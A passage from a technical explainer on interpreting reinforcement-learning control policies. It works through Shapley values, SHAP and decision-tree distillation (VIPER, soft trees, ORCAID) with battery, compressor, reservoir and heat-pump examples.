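With more inputs, every pair, triple and larger group has its own interaction share.

This example weights the small battery's six states equally, which matches how often the best policy visits them in the long run. The average action is 0, and the agent trades in four of the six states, so the variance is 4/6, or 2/3. The average action is +2/3 at a price of 20 and −2/3 at 60. These two averages have a variance of 4/9, so the price share is (4/9)/(2/3) = 2/3. The averages by storage level are +1/2, 0 and −1/2, with a variance of 1/6, so the storage share is 1/4. The remaining 1/12 is interaction, since a change in price shifts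 the action by two steps when the battery is half full and by one step otherwise.

The policy that never trades once it has one unit in storage has the same averaged map as the best policy, but its Sobol shares are 1/3 for price, 1/2 for storage and 1/6 for their interaction.

The shares have no sign, so a large price share could mean that the agent buys at low prices or that it buys at high ones. The shares depend on the conditions as well as the policy. If the price stays at 20 for a month, the price share for that month is zero, even though the policy has not changed.

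### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who produce it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

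In an explanation of a policy, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the action. Let v(C) be the action to expect when the agent knows only the inputs in the set C. The Shapley value of input *i* is its average contribution over every order in which the agent could learn the *n* inputs:

φ_i = sum, over all sets C without i, of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four fairness conditions. The players' credits must add up to the difference between the actual payoff and the payoff with no players. Two players who always add the same amount must receive the same credit, and a player who never adds anything must receive none. If the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's credits from the two games must add in the same way.

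When the small battery holds one unit and the price is 20, the agent buys, so the action is +1. The expected action is 0 if neither input is known, 2/3 if only the price is known, and 0 if only the storage level is known. If the price is revealed first, it contributes 2/3 and the storage level then adds 1/3. If the storage level is revealed first, it contributes 0 and the price then adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, the price contributes 5/6 and the storage level 1/6.

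Shapley values can also explain why an agent does nothing. When the battery is full and the price is 20, the agent holds. Price contributes +7/12 and storage −7/12, so the low price favours a purchase and the full battery cancels that effect.

To summarise a whole policy, investigators usually average the absolute values of these contributions over all states. Averaging the signed values is useless because Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's average contribution to an action's probability is always zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. In the small battery, the price contributions are 7/12, 5/6 and 7/12 at a price of 20, and the same numbers with a minus sign at 60, so they cancel. The absolute values average 2/3 for price and 7/18 for storage. These averages rank the inputs but do not show the direction of each effect.

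### Baselines and correlated inputs

Every Shapley value is relative to a baseline, the action expected when no inputs are known. The result of 5/6 and 1/6 uses the average over all six states. Other baselines give very different results for the same purchase:

| Baseline | Action at the baseline | Price | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all six states | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Full battery, price 20 | hold (0) | 0 | 1 |
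| One unit, price 60 | sell (−1) | 2 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The agent bought instead of holding because the battery had room, and it bought instead of selling because the price was low. A Shapley value is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

The contributions also depend on how the actions are coded. If buying is +1 and selling is −1, an even chance of either averages to 0 and looks like holding, as it does on an averaged map. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by explaining the probability of the chosen action. The probability of buying is 1/3 with neither input known, 2/3 with only the price known, 1/2 with only the storage level known, and 1 with both known. Price then contributes 5/12 and storage 1/4. Storage's share of the total rises from one-sixth to three-eighths because knowing that the battery contains one unit rules out holding.

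Correlated inputs also raise the problem of how to fill in the inputs that the agent is assumed not to know. The marginal method draws their values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional method draws their values only from states that match the known inputs.

Suppose the small battery's agent also receives a tariff label, which is "off-peak" whenever the price is 20 and "peak" whenever it is 60. The policy does not use the label. For the same purchase, the marginal method assigns 0.83 to price, 0.17 to storage and nothing to the label. The conditional method assigns 0.39 each to price and the label, because each can be inferred from the other, and 0.22 to storage. It would produce the same numbers for a policy that used the label instead of the price.

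Beechey and colleagues generally prefer the conditional method because the marginal method, like an averaged map, can evaluate the policy on states that do not exist, such as a price of 20 with a "peak" label. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every input to some extent, so the marginal method's guarantee that an unused input scores zero rarely matters in practice.

The marginal method has an advantage, however, for an operator who plans to change the tariff, because the operator needs to know whether the agent follows the price or the label, and the conditional method cannot distinguish the two. The most direct test is to change the price, keep the label fixed, and query the policy.

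### Compressed air in a factory

In a compressed-air system, compressors fill a storage tank, factory tools draw air from it, and the pressure shows how full it is. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for a tool factory with one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The agent receives the pressure, a forecast of air demand and the current level of each compressor, and sets the compressors' output. The reward penalises energy costs, excess pressure and frequent switching.

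The researchers trained the agent in a simulation based on about two weeks of factory measurements. They tested four configurations: one compressor with a one-step (five-second) forecast, and all three compressors with forecasts of one, three or five steps.

The researchers began with input sweeps, which amount to slices of a policy map. They fixed the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and, at each one, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the agent increased output as demand rose, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three, as if it were starting one machine after another. Three of the five pressures exceed the system's 8-bar limit. The agent stayed within that limit on the day the researchers show in detail, so part of each sweep may cover states that rarely occur in operation.

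Bezold and colleagues generated 800 random states for the gradients. They computed the Shapley values with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used software package that, as Saulières explains, saves time by sampling only some of the possible sets of inputs. They applied it to 120 test states, with 1,024 others as the baseline. Both methods rank pressure first in every configuration, and the demand forecast for the next step usually comes second.

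With three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranks the level of one compressor above the first forecast, while the gradients rank that forecast above all compressor levels. Bezold and colleagues suggest that interactions between inputs make compressor levels more important in the larger configurations. A threshold could also explain the disagreement, because the gradient is zero on either side of a jump in the policy, but the jump still affects SHAP values. Varying that compressor's level while holding the other inputs fixed would show whether the policy contains such a jump.

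Bezold and colleagues treat the broad agreement between the methods as robust evidence that pressure and forecasts govern the policy, but it is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be because both methods used randomly generated states. Pressure, demand and compressor levels move together in a running factory, so many of those states may never occur. *ReShap* (2026) describes a procedure that reduces this risk by computing Shapley values only for states recorded while the trained policy runs.

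The SHAP scores for compressor levels may also be low because they are computed for the combined output of all compressors. If the agent uses a compressor's level to decide which machine should carry the load, the total output may stay the same, and the level then scores zero.

The researchers also applied SHAP to an agent trained for only five iterations in the configuration where the methods disagree. SHAP ranked the level of one compressor as the most important input, ahead of pressure. The researchers conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But SHAP may have described this agent correctly. An agent that responds more to a compressor's level than to the pressure has not learned to control the pressure, and a ranking that shows this is useful. The result also shows that SHAP does not rank pressure first for every policy.

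SHAP also shows whether each input pushed the agent's output up or down in an individual decision. In nine test cases that combined low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high forecast demand, low pressure and high forecast demand pushed output up, while high pressure pushed it down. A sensible operator would respond the same way, and the results agree with the sweeps.

The attributions give little information about how much energy the agent saves. On one representative day, the agent used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller because it kept the average pressure lower. Bezold and colleagues leave a comparison over many days to later work.

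### Reservoirs through the year

A single ranking of inputs for the whole year can hide seasonal changes, particularly for a reservoir that must hold back floods in one season and supply farms in another. Time-varying sensitivity analysis calculates each input's importance separately for different times of the year. *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2019) used it to study operating policies for reservoirs in the Red River basin in Vietnam.

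A training guide, Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, classes the technique as a local, variance-based method. Such methods combine the policy's gradients with the variation of the inputs. In a common approximation, the variance of the release at a given time of year is

Var(a) ≈ sum over inputs of (∂π/∂s_i)² Var(s_i) + sum over pairs of 2 (∂π/∂s_i)(∂π/∂s_j) Cov(s_i, s_j)

An input has a large term if the policy responds strongly to it and it varies a lot at that time. For example, if a reservoir reaches almost the same level every June but very different levels in September, the level can account for little of the variation in June releases and much of it in September, even if the policy's slope is the same in both months. The covariance terms account for inputs that move together, whereas ordinary Sobol shares rely on the assumption that inputs vary independently.

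*What is controlling our control rules?* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2018), an earlier version of the study, describes four major reservoirs that protect Hanoi from floods, supply water for irrigation and generate electricity. The government's guidelines are a sequence of if-then rules. Optimised policies that used the same information did better on every objective. The sensitivity analysis indicates that these policies adapted their use of information to changing river conditions and coordinated it better across the reservoirs.

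Giuliani and Castelletti also found that the importance of each input varied considerably between policies, depending on how each policy balanced the conflicting objectives. A list of important inputs for the Red River basin therefore applies only to a particular policy, and an operator who changes the priorities needs a new list.

These policies came from direct policy search, a relative of reinforcement learning. The method writes the release policy as functions with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, and simulates many parameter values to find those that perform best (Corzo, Solomatine and Angarita, 2020, *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search*). It needs no Q-values and makes no correction after each step. Sensitivity analysis uses only the finished policy, so it works equally well on a reinforcement-learning agent. Corzo and colleagues add that reservoir operators generally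 avoid such black-box functions for real-time control and prefer simpler tools with a clear link to the system's physics.

The same analysis can help determine which forecasts an operator needs. In *Diagnosing the Time-Varying Value of Forecasts in Multiobjective Reservoir Control*, Doering, Quinn and colleagues (2021) applied it to the Conowingo Dam in the lower Susquehanna basin in the United States. They compared forecasts with different lead times, separately and in combination.

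*DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to plan a chain of three reservoirs in Oregon, with 479 MW of hydropower operated together with 1,500 MW of wind and solar power. Each day, the agent sets end-of-day storage targets. Its inputs are the date, prices, current storage, forecasts of river inflow and renewable output, and seasonal upper and lower storage limits based on the operators' experience. If total storage leaves that range during training, the simulated year ends and the agent loses all later revenue.

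In simulations of the 2023 water year, the agent earned $326.0 million after penalties for delivering less power than promised. The operator's current rule, which aims to end each day at the level where it began, earned $323.3 million.

Chen and colleagues used SHAP to explain the storage target for the uppermost reservoir in the drier season (May to October), the wetter season (November to January) and the transition between them. The renewable forecast, the electricity price and the reservoir's current storage were among the four most influential short-term factors in every season. A high renewable forecast raised the target in all three. They interpret this as saving water to cover sudden drops in wind or solar output. The effect of the price varied by season, which a single ranking for the year would not have shown.

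The SHAP values were much smaller in the drier season. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent then responds less to short-term conditions and prioritizes keeping enough water stored. This is plausible, but the values would also be smaller if prices, forecasts and storage varied less in those months. Comparing how much each input varies by season would help separate the two explanations.

They also argue that the changing effect of price shows the agent prioritizes seasonal storage over revenue. The SHAP values are weak evidence for this, because prices may be correlated with renewable output and river inflow, and those correlations may differ by season. The storage record is stronger evidence. In the 2023 simulation, the agent never let storage fall below the lower limit, while the operator's rule did so twice, and storage had not recovered from the second decline by the end of the year.

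### Single actions and sequences

Some researchers reject SHAP for reinforcement learning altogether. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* argues that SHAP produces unstable and inconsistent attributions because a policy depends on sequences of states and actions, not on independent contributions from each input. By this argument, additive methods such as SHAP suit single predictions better than control. The study did not test SHAP on its agents, so it provides no evidence of the instability.

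The team instead measured importance by removing an input and training a new agent. Its best agent's profit fell from €568 to €31 without price and to about €33 without humidity. But an agent trained with a different algorithm earned more without price than with it, and more still without humidity. Beechey and colleagues point out that retraining with fewer inputs creates a different learning problem, so the new agent need not act as the original would without the input. Retraining therefore shows whether an agent could manage without humidity, but it doesn't show whether the existing agent uses it.

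The objection to SHAP is mistaken about individual actions, because a policy without memory computes each action from the current state alone. Earlier decisions explain why the battery is half full, but the purchase made at that charge level and a price of 20 is a single output, like a classifier's prediction. Shapley values also do not require inputs to act independently, because they divide the effect of any interaction among the inputs involved. Only the marginal method treats the inputs as statistically independent.

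The objection is stronger when an agent has memory. Bezold and colleagues' network includes an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. The agent's actions can therefore depend on earlier inputs, and attributing those actions only to the current inputs leaves the earlier ones out.

It is also right that the attribution of an action does not explain the action's long-term results. Beechey and colleagues address this by distinguishing three things to explain:

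- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes an action. To find an input's contribution, the investigator compares that probability with and without the input.
- **Outcome** is the return the agent can expect to achieve. The agent lacks some inputs whenever it is in the state under study, but follows its normal policy everywhere else.
- **Prediction** is an estimate of the return. An observer making the estimate lacks some inputs, while the agent sees everything and acts as usual.

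For the small battery's purchase with one unit in store and a price of 20, the results are:

| What is explained | Neither input known | Both known | Price | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of buying | 0.33 | 1 | +0.42 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 102.2 | 130.7 | +26.6 | +1.9 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 133.3 | 130.7 | −6.1 | +3.4 |

The low price makes a purchase more likely. Knowing the price also adds 26.6 to the return, because an agent that did not know the price might sell at 20. Yet the low price reduces the predicted return by 6.1, because a stored unit is worth more when the agent can immediately sell it for 60. Someone who used SHAP on the agent's value estimates to explain the purchase would therefore conclude that the low price counted against buying.

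Beechey and colleagues identify several earlier studies that applied SHAP to value estimates, and warn against interpreting such results as explanations of behaviour. In noughts and crosses, their clearest example, every game between perfect players is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square contributes to it. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, those marks strongly affect the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block the third.

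The outcome measure covers consequences over many later steps, which answers much of the Karlsruhe team's objection. But it still explains only one state at a time, so if four separate sales leave a battery empty by evening, it does not show which sale was responsible.

Plotting SHAP values over time still gives only a series of separate explanations. Bezold and colleagues produced such plots for what they call closed-loop operation, but they varied demand or pressure in a preset pattern and kept the other inputs fixed. The agent's actions therefore did not affect the states that followed.

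Beechey and colleagues also stress that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people can easily misread them. In their own earlier paper, they accidentally swapped the contributions of two inputs in one example, then explained the wrong numbers by considering only some of the possible sets of inputs.

### Shapley values for large agents

With *n* inputs, there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. The small battery has four sets, but Kang and colleagues' 74 inputs would give about 2 × 10²². Beechey and colleagues reached the practical limit of exact calculation with a version of Minesweeper that had 16 inputs and about 175,000 states.

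Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train neural networks to estimate the values, a method they call FastSVERL. For explanations of behaviour, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent and record the states it visits.
2. Hide a random set of inputs in each state and train one network to predict the agent's action probabilities from the rest. Many states look the same once some inputs are hidden, so the network learns their average, which is the conditional v(C).
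3. Train a second network to output one contribution per input, so that the contributions of the inputs in any set C add up as closely as possible to v(C) minus the baseline.
4. Adjust the contributions so that together they equal the difference between the actual action probability and the baseline.

After training, the second network can explain any action in a single calculation. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return when the agent lacks some inputs in the state being studied.

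In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek compared the estimates with exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, although errors in one network carried over to the next. They also tested larger versions with 24 to 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states. The number of training updates was similar across versions, at about 1.1 to 1.3 million for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second. Exact values are unavailable at that size, so these tests show that training converges but not that the explanations are accurate.

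A variant of the method omits the first network. To estimate v(C), it uses the agent's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the known inputs. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small version of Mastermind, the variant halved the training time and gave more accurate results.

The method is not yet ready for most storage agents. The experiments used discrete actions, but many batteries and compressors can adjust their output continuously. Storage levels and prices are also continuous, so an agent's records rarely contain several states that match exactly on the known inputs. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another model to estimate how often the agent visits each kind of state. The explanations would then also depend on that model's accuracy, especially in states the agent has rarely visited.

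## Copying the policy into a tree or a set of rules

A Shapley value explains one action in one state, so an operator who wants to know when the agent charges, holds and discharges would have to read thousands of them. The operator can learn this more directly from a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, that an investigator fits to imitate the whole policy. Karimi Madahi and colleagues used the same distillation for their repair, but they copied the policy into another neural network rather than a readable model.

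A surrogate explains the agent only if it behaves like the agent. Researchers check this by counting how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent, and by running the surrogate in the agent's place and measuring its return. A surrogate can do well on one check and poorly on the other.

### Fitting the copy

For the small battery, a tree with three tests reproduces the best policy exactly. The top test is whether the price is below 40. If it is, the agent buys unless the battery is full. If not, the agent sells unless the battery is empty.

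The usual algorithm for finding such a tree in data is CART (classification and regression trees). It tries every input and cutoff, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Copying a policy takes several rounds of this:

1. Run the agent and record each state and action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree control the system and record the states it reaches.
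4. Query the agent for its action in each of those states.
5. Add the new states and actions to the records, fit a new tree and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in a separate test.

Steps 3 to 5 come from DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 imitation-learning method. They matter because the copy's actions affect which states it reaches next, so one wrong action can lead to states missing from the agent's records. For example, the run-down agent never fills the battery if it starts empty. A tree that mistakenly buys a second unit reaches a full battery with no example of what to do there. Querying the agent provides one, but the agent has no experience of a full battery either, so the tree may be copying an arbitrary output.

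The full procedure requires a simulator and the ability to query the agent in any state, but not the agent's weights. An investigator with only a year of operating logs has to stop after step 2.

### VIPER and critical states

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weighting to this procedure and called the result VIPER. DAgger treats all disagreements alike, but the agent's Q-values show that some mistakes cost far more than others. VIPER gives each recorded state the weight

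w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the return the agent expects and the return after the worst possible action. It then draws training examples with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits the tree with ordinary CART. If the agent has a policy network but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with the example of a corridor. The agent starts in the middle. A door one cell before the left end leads to the full reward, the left end gives no reward, and the right end gives slightly less than the full reward. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. A copy that always walks left matches this policy everywhere except at the door but gets no reward, while a copy that always walks right gets nearly the full reward despite matching the policy almost nowhere.

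The weighting also makes trees smaller. In the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues matched the agent's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes (tests and end points), compared with 7,967 for DAgger without weights. A tree of 127 nodes scored 20. For cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, one test was enough. For a simulated running robot with continuous actions, a tree of 9,757 nodes achieved 96% of the agent's return. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act together.

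The main reason for using trees was that software can prove things about them. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail in that position. Adding one condition at the top of the tree fixed the fault, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The proof covers only the tree, so it is useful to an operator who replaces the network with the tree but guarantees nothing about the network.

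### Agreement and return

The usual measure of fidelity, which *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) calculates on 20,000 states held back from training, is

fidelity = states in which copy and agent choose the same action / all states tested

The small battery example shows how this measure can mislead. One copy is the rule "buy at 20, sell at 60", and the battery ignores impossible trades. The other copy matches the agent except that it never buys when the battery is empty.

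| State | Agent | VIPER weight | "Buy at 20, sell at 60" | Never buys when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 20 | buy | 18.9 | buy | **hold** |
| Empty, 60 | hold | 21.1 | **sell** (ignored) | hold |
| One unit, 20 | buy | 25.5 | buy | buy |
| One unit, 60 | sell | 54.5 | sell | sell |
| Full, 20 | hold | 6.5 | **buy** (ignored) | hold |
| Full, 60 | sell | 33.5 | sell | sell |

The simple rule matches the agent's action in 4 of 6 states and earns the full profit of 13.3 an hour. The other copy matches in 5 of 6, but it eventually sells its last unit, never buys another, and earns nothing from then on.

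VIPER's weights do not correct this ranking by themselves. If each state counts in proportion to its weight, the simple rule scores 83% and the copy that stops trading 88%. The weight assumes that any mistake is the worst one possible. With an empty battery and a price of 60, the worst action is to buy, whereas the rule attempts a sale that has no effect. It is more accurate to measure the cost of what the copy actually does:

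loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, copy's action)

This loss is zero everywhere for the simple rule. The other copy loses 18.9 whenever it holds with an empty battery and a price of 20, because buying has a Q-value of 104.1 and holding has 85.2. Once its battery is empty, the copy is in that state half the time, so it loses about 9.5 an hour on average. With a discount of 0.9, these losses add up to 94.7, which is the entire expected return from an empty battery under the best policy. Bastani and colleagues prove the equivalent result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the losses summed over the states the copy itself visits equal the return it gives up.

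The calculation also shows why the copy has to act before the final fit. The one bad state makes up a sixth of the agent's records but soon makes up about half of the copy's own, so the next tree has plenty of examples of the agent buying there.

In larger tasks, too, how often a copy matches its agent's actions can be a poor guide to how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fitted simple models to agents that play Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one copy matched its agent's action 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree that matched its agent only 54.7% of the time scored higher than the agent.

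Agreement is also easy to achieve when an agent hardly varies its actions. *ReShap* omits one type of copy for an agent in both games because the agent took the same action throughout the recorded runs. A rule that always predicts that action would have perfect fidelity on those records. If a battery agent idles 90% of the time, a copy that never trades agrees with it 90% of the time.

A high return can be just as misleading. If copying the run-down agent produced the reserve policy, the copy would earn the same 10 an hour but choose a different action whenever the battery held one unit, so it would work well as a controller but give a false explanation of the agent. The Road Runner tree has a similar problem. It outscores its agent but often acts differently, so it cannot be an accurate account of what the agent does.

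The copy's return matters most to someone who wants to replace the agent, while how closely its actions match the agent's matters most to someone who wants to understand the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the two separately for a tree, and also tests how often the tree keeps a system balanced for 1,000 steps.

### A battery in an office building

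*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* shows how much performance a copy can lose. The study used three summer months of data from an office building with solar panels and a battery, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The best agent gained €568 over the building's existing controller. The tree fitted to that agent, which was at most five tests deep, gained €29, about 5% as much.

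The researchers don't report how often the tree and the agent choose the same action, so the cause of the loss is uncertain. One possible cause is rounding: the agent can choose any current from −60 to 60 amperes, but the researchers reduced its actions to charge, idle and discharge before fitting the tree. Five levels of tests may also be too few. Or the tree may choose badly in states that the agent rarely meets, since the researchers describe fitting it after training but don't describe letting it act and then asking the agent what it would do in the states the tree reached. They could separate the first cause from the other two by running the agent itself with its currents rounded to three values. If its profit also fell to about €29, the rounding would explain the loss.

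When a controller tries to overfill or overdraw this battery, the simulation leaves the battery idle and imposes a penalty. The small battery's one-test rule would lose money under those conditions. The tree's most prominent branch discharges the battery above 90% charge. The tree doesn't show the reason for this rule, but it may be the penalty, because keeping the charge away from the limit prevents overfilling.

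The branch that uses humidity is harder to interpret. The agent's inputs include the day, month and year but not the hour. Humidity usually rises at night and falls in the afternoon, so the agent may use it to estimate the time of day. But CART can also choose humidity just because it correlates with an input that the agent does use.

When the researchers ran the same trained agent on a simulated building and fitted a new tree, that tree relied mainly on the state of charge and solar output. Price, price forecast and humidity, all prominent in the original tree, were no longer major factors. A tree therefore describes the agent under the conditions in which its data were collected, and an operator should fit a new one for a different building or season.

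The team suggests that the tree could replace the existing controller because it earns more and anyone can read it, but a €29 advantage in one test period is weak evidence for replacing it. When they fitted another tree to the existing controller's records, it did €1,420 worse than the controller, so a copy made from logs can fail badly.

The team's retraining experiment also covered inputs other than price and humidity. These are the gains in euros for the four training algorithms they report:

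| Input removed | A2C | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 | −132 | −21 |
| State of charge | −294 | −368 | 9 | −61 |
| Solar output | 357 | 62 | −4 | −222 |
| Demand | 591 | 436 | 152 | −50 |
| Price | 31 | 310 | −430 | 31 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 | −7 | −5 |
| Price forecast | 332 | 212 | −1,573 | −7 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 | −824 | 66 |

The researchers conclude that all of these inputs are important, except current demand in the case of A2C and PPO. But for every input in the table, at least one algorithm earned more without it. That includes the state of charge, even though an agent can hardly manage a battery well without knowing how full it is.

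Chance in training could produce much of this. The study reports one figure per cell, with no repeat runs and no measure of spread. The researchers also tuned the random seed along with other settings, so the A2C agent's €568 may partly reflect a lucky seed. Two pairs of results are identical to the cent. A2C and DQN both earned €31.03 without price. SAC without the demand forecast and DQN without the price forecast both lost €6.89. Either the agents in each pair settled on the same trivial behaviour or the table contains errors.

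Even with many runs per cell, retraining would show only what an algorithm can learn without an input, not what the finished agent uses.

### Soft trees for a heat pump

An ordinary test sends a state entirely to one branch, so a small change in the cutoff often changes nothing and then suddenly changes an action. This rules out the gradient methods that train neural networks. Soft trees, which *SkillTree* (2024) credits to Frosst and Hinton (2017), avoid the problem by sending each state down both branches with different probabilities:

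P(left) = σ(α(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* their weights and *b* an offset, and *α* sets how sharp the test is. If *α* is 1, the weight on price is −0.2 and the offset is 8, the probability of going left is 98% at a price of 20, 50% at 40 and 2% at 60. Each end point, or leaf, holds a set of action probabilities, and the tree outputs the average of these sets, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Training adjusts the weights and leaves until this output is close to the agent's.

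The finished soft tree is not easy to read, because every test may involve every input. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) therefore hardens the tree after training by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each test.

Hardening can destroy a good test. In the small battery, "price + 20 × storage level is below 50" is true in exactly the two states where the best policy buys. Once both inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, they have equal weights in this test, and dropping either one makes it fail. Agreement and return should therefore be measured on the hardened tree, since that is the one people will read.

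A further difficulty is that soft trees are normally full. Every branch has the same depth, so a tree with five levels has 31 tests even if the agent's behaviour is simple in most states. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead grow the tree one test at a time:

1. Train a single test on all the recorded states.
2. Measure how far the action probabilities in each leaf differ from the agent's.
3. Replace the worst leaf with a new test, and train it only on the states that reach it.
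4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree has the permitted number of tests.

Earlier tests stay fixed, which makes training more stable but also means that a poor early test remains in the tree.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues tried copying a policy into decision trees on a simulated heat pump. The agent's inputs are the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and it chooses one of five power levels. Its reward penalises discomfort and electricity costs. They trained the agent and the trees on two months of data, then compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests over 14 other days. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the agent's daily reward than full trees of the same size.

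The paper reports its results only as box plots of daily reward and doesn't measure how closely the tree matches the agent's policy. The results support using an uneven tree to control this heat pump, but they do not show that the tree's tests describe the agent's policy. They also cover only two weeks, a small part of a heating season.

Soft training is not always necessary. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) copied a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters into soft and ordinary trees two to nine levels deep, and both types matched the network's performance.

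### Slanted boundaries for continuous actions

One sum, the price plus 20 times the storage level, is enough to describe the small battery's whole policy. The agent buys when the sum is below 50, sells when it is above 70 and otherwise holds. This description needs two tests instead of three, and it shows that the agent sensibly pays less for another unit when it already has some in store. On a map of price against storage level, each test is a slanted line. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a cutoff, so it can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase of many cutoffs.

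*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses slanted tests to copy agents with continuous actions, such as a motor's force. The method groups the visited states into clusters, so that common states do not crowd out rare ones, and makes small random changes to produce new states on which to query the agent. It then builds a tree with slanted tests and fits a linear formula for the action in each leaf. To simplify the tree, it removes inputs that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions that one formula can cover. It then runs the copy and refits it using states where the copy's actions differ greatly from the agent's.

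In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, this produced two rules that performed as well as the agent. In one region the force is 0.8 × position + 0.4, and in the other it is 0.6 × position − 0.5 × speed − 0.9.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared their rules with ordinary trees and two established rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine tasks. Cubist fits a linear formula to each rule but tests one input at a time, and RuleFit adds up the effects of many rules in a single formula. Each figure is an average over nine runs, with three copies of each of three trained agents. Error is the mean squared difference between the copy's action and the agent's, multiplied by 1,000.

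| Task | Copy | Error | Share of agent's return | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | ORCAID | 17 | 98% | 24 |
| | Ordinary tree | 20 | 99% | 185 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | ORCAID | 12 | 103% | 146 |
| | Cubist | 12 | 69% | 1,595 |
| | Ordinary tree | 42 | 5% | 4,147 |
| Hopping robot | ORCAID | 51 | 89% | 720 |
| | Ordinary tree | 56 | 17% | 4,238 |
| | RuleFit | 77 | 85% | 287 |

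Here too, closer agreement with the policy does not always bring a higher return. On the hopping robot, RuleFit has a larger error than the ordinary tree but earns five times the return. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist have the same error, but Cubist loses almost a third of the return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such differences to small deviations that build up over time and lead the copy into different states.

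The size column overstates the size of ordinary trees because it counts every input once for each leaf, although an ordinary leaf contains only a constant action. In Mountain Car, which has two inputs, a tree with a single test has a size of 6. Correcting this would not change the order there, because the ordinary tree still has many more conditions than ORCAID's rules.

Having fewer rules also doesn't necessarily make a policy easier to read. For a simulated swimming robot, ORCAID found two regions, but the test that separates them combines five measurements, and the formulas for the two motors use up to seven each. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models, rather than people, to judge readability. The models generally rated ORCAID's policies as more readable than ordinary trees, but split evenly on the hopping robot and on a running robot.

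The rules helped find weaknesses in the agents. The swimming robot is symmetrical, so a good policy should treat mirror-image positions alike. The researchers mirrored some of the extracted rules and let them override the agent in the corresponding states. This raised the return by up to 4.2%, which suggests the agent had not fully learned the symmetry. The test is stronger evidence than the rules alone because it changes the agent's behaviour and measures the result.

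### Logic programs

Trees and formulas use the agent's own inputs, such as coordinates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rules written in terms that people choose, such as "carrying a shelf" or "another car is close". Inductive logic programming finds such rules from examples.

The investigator first defines a vocabulary for the rules and a way to translate the agent's states into it. Each recorded step then becomes an example in which the rules, given the facts that describe the state, should produce the action the agent took and no other. A search program called ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. The method does not need to query the agent further, so it also works with logs.

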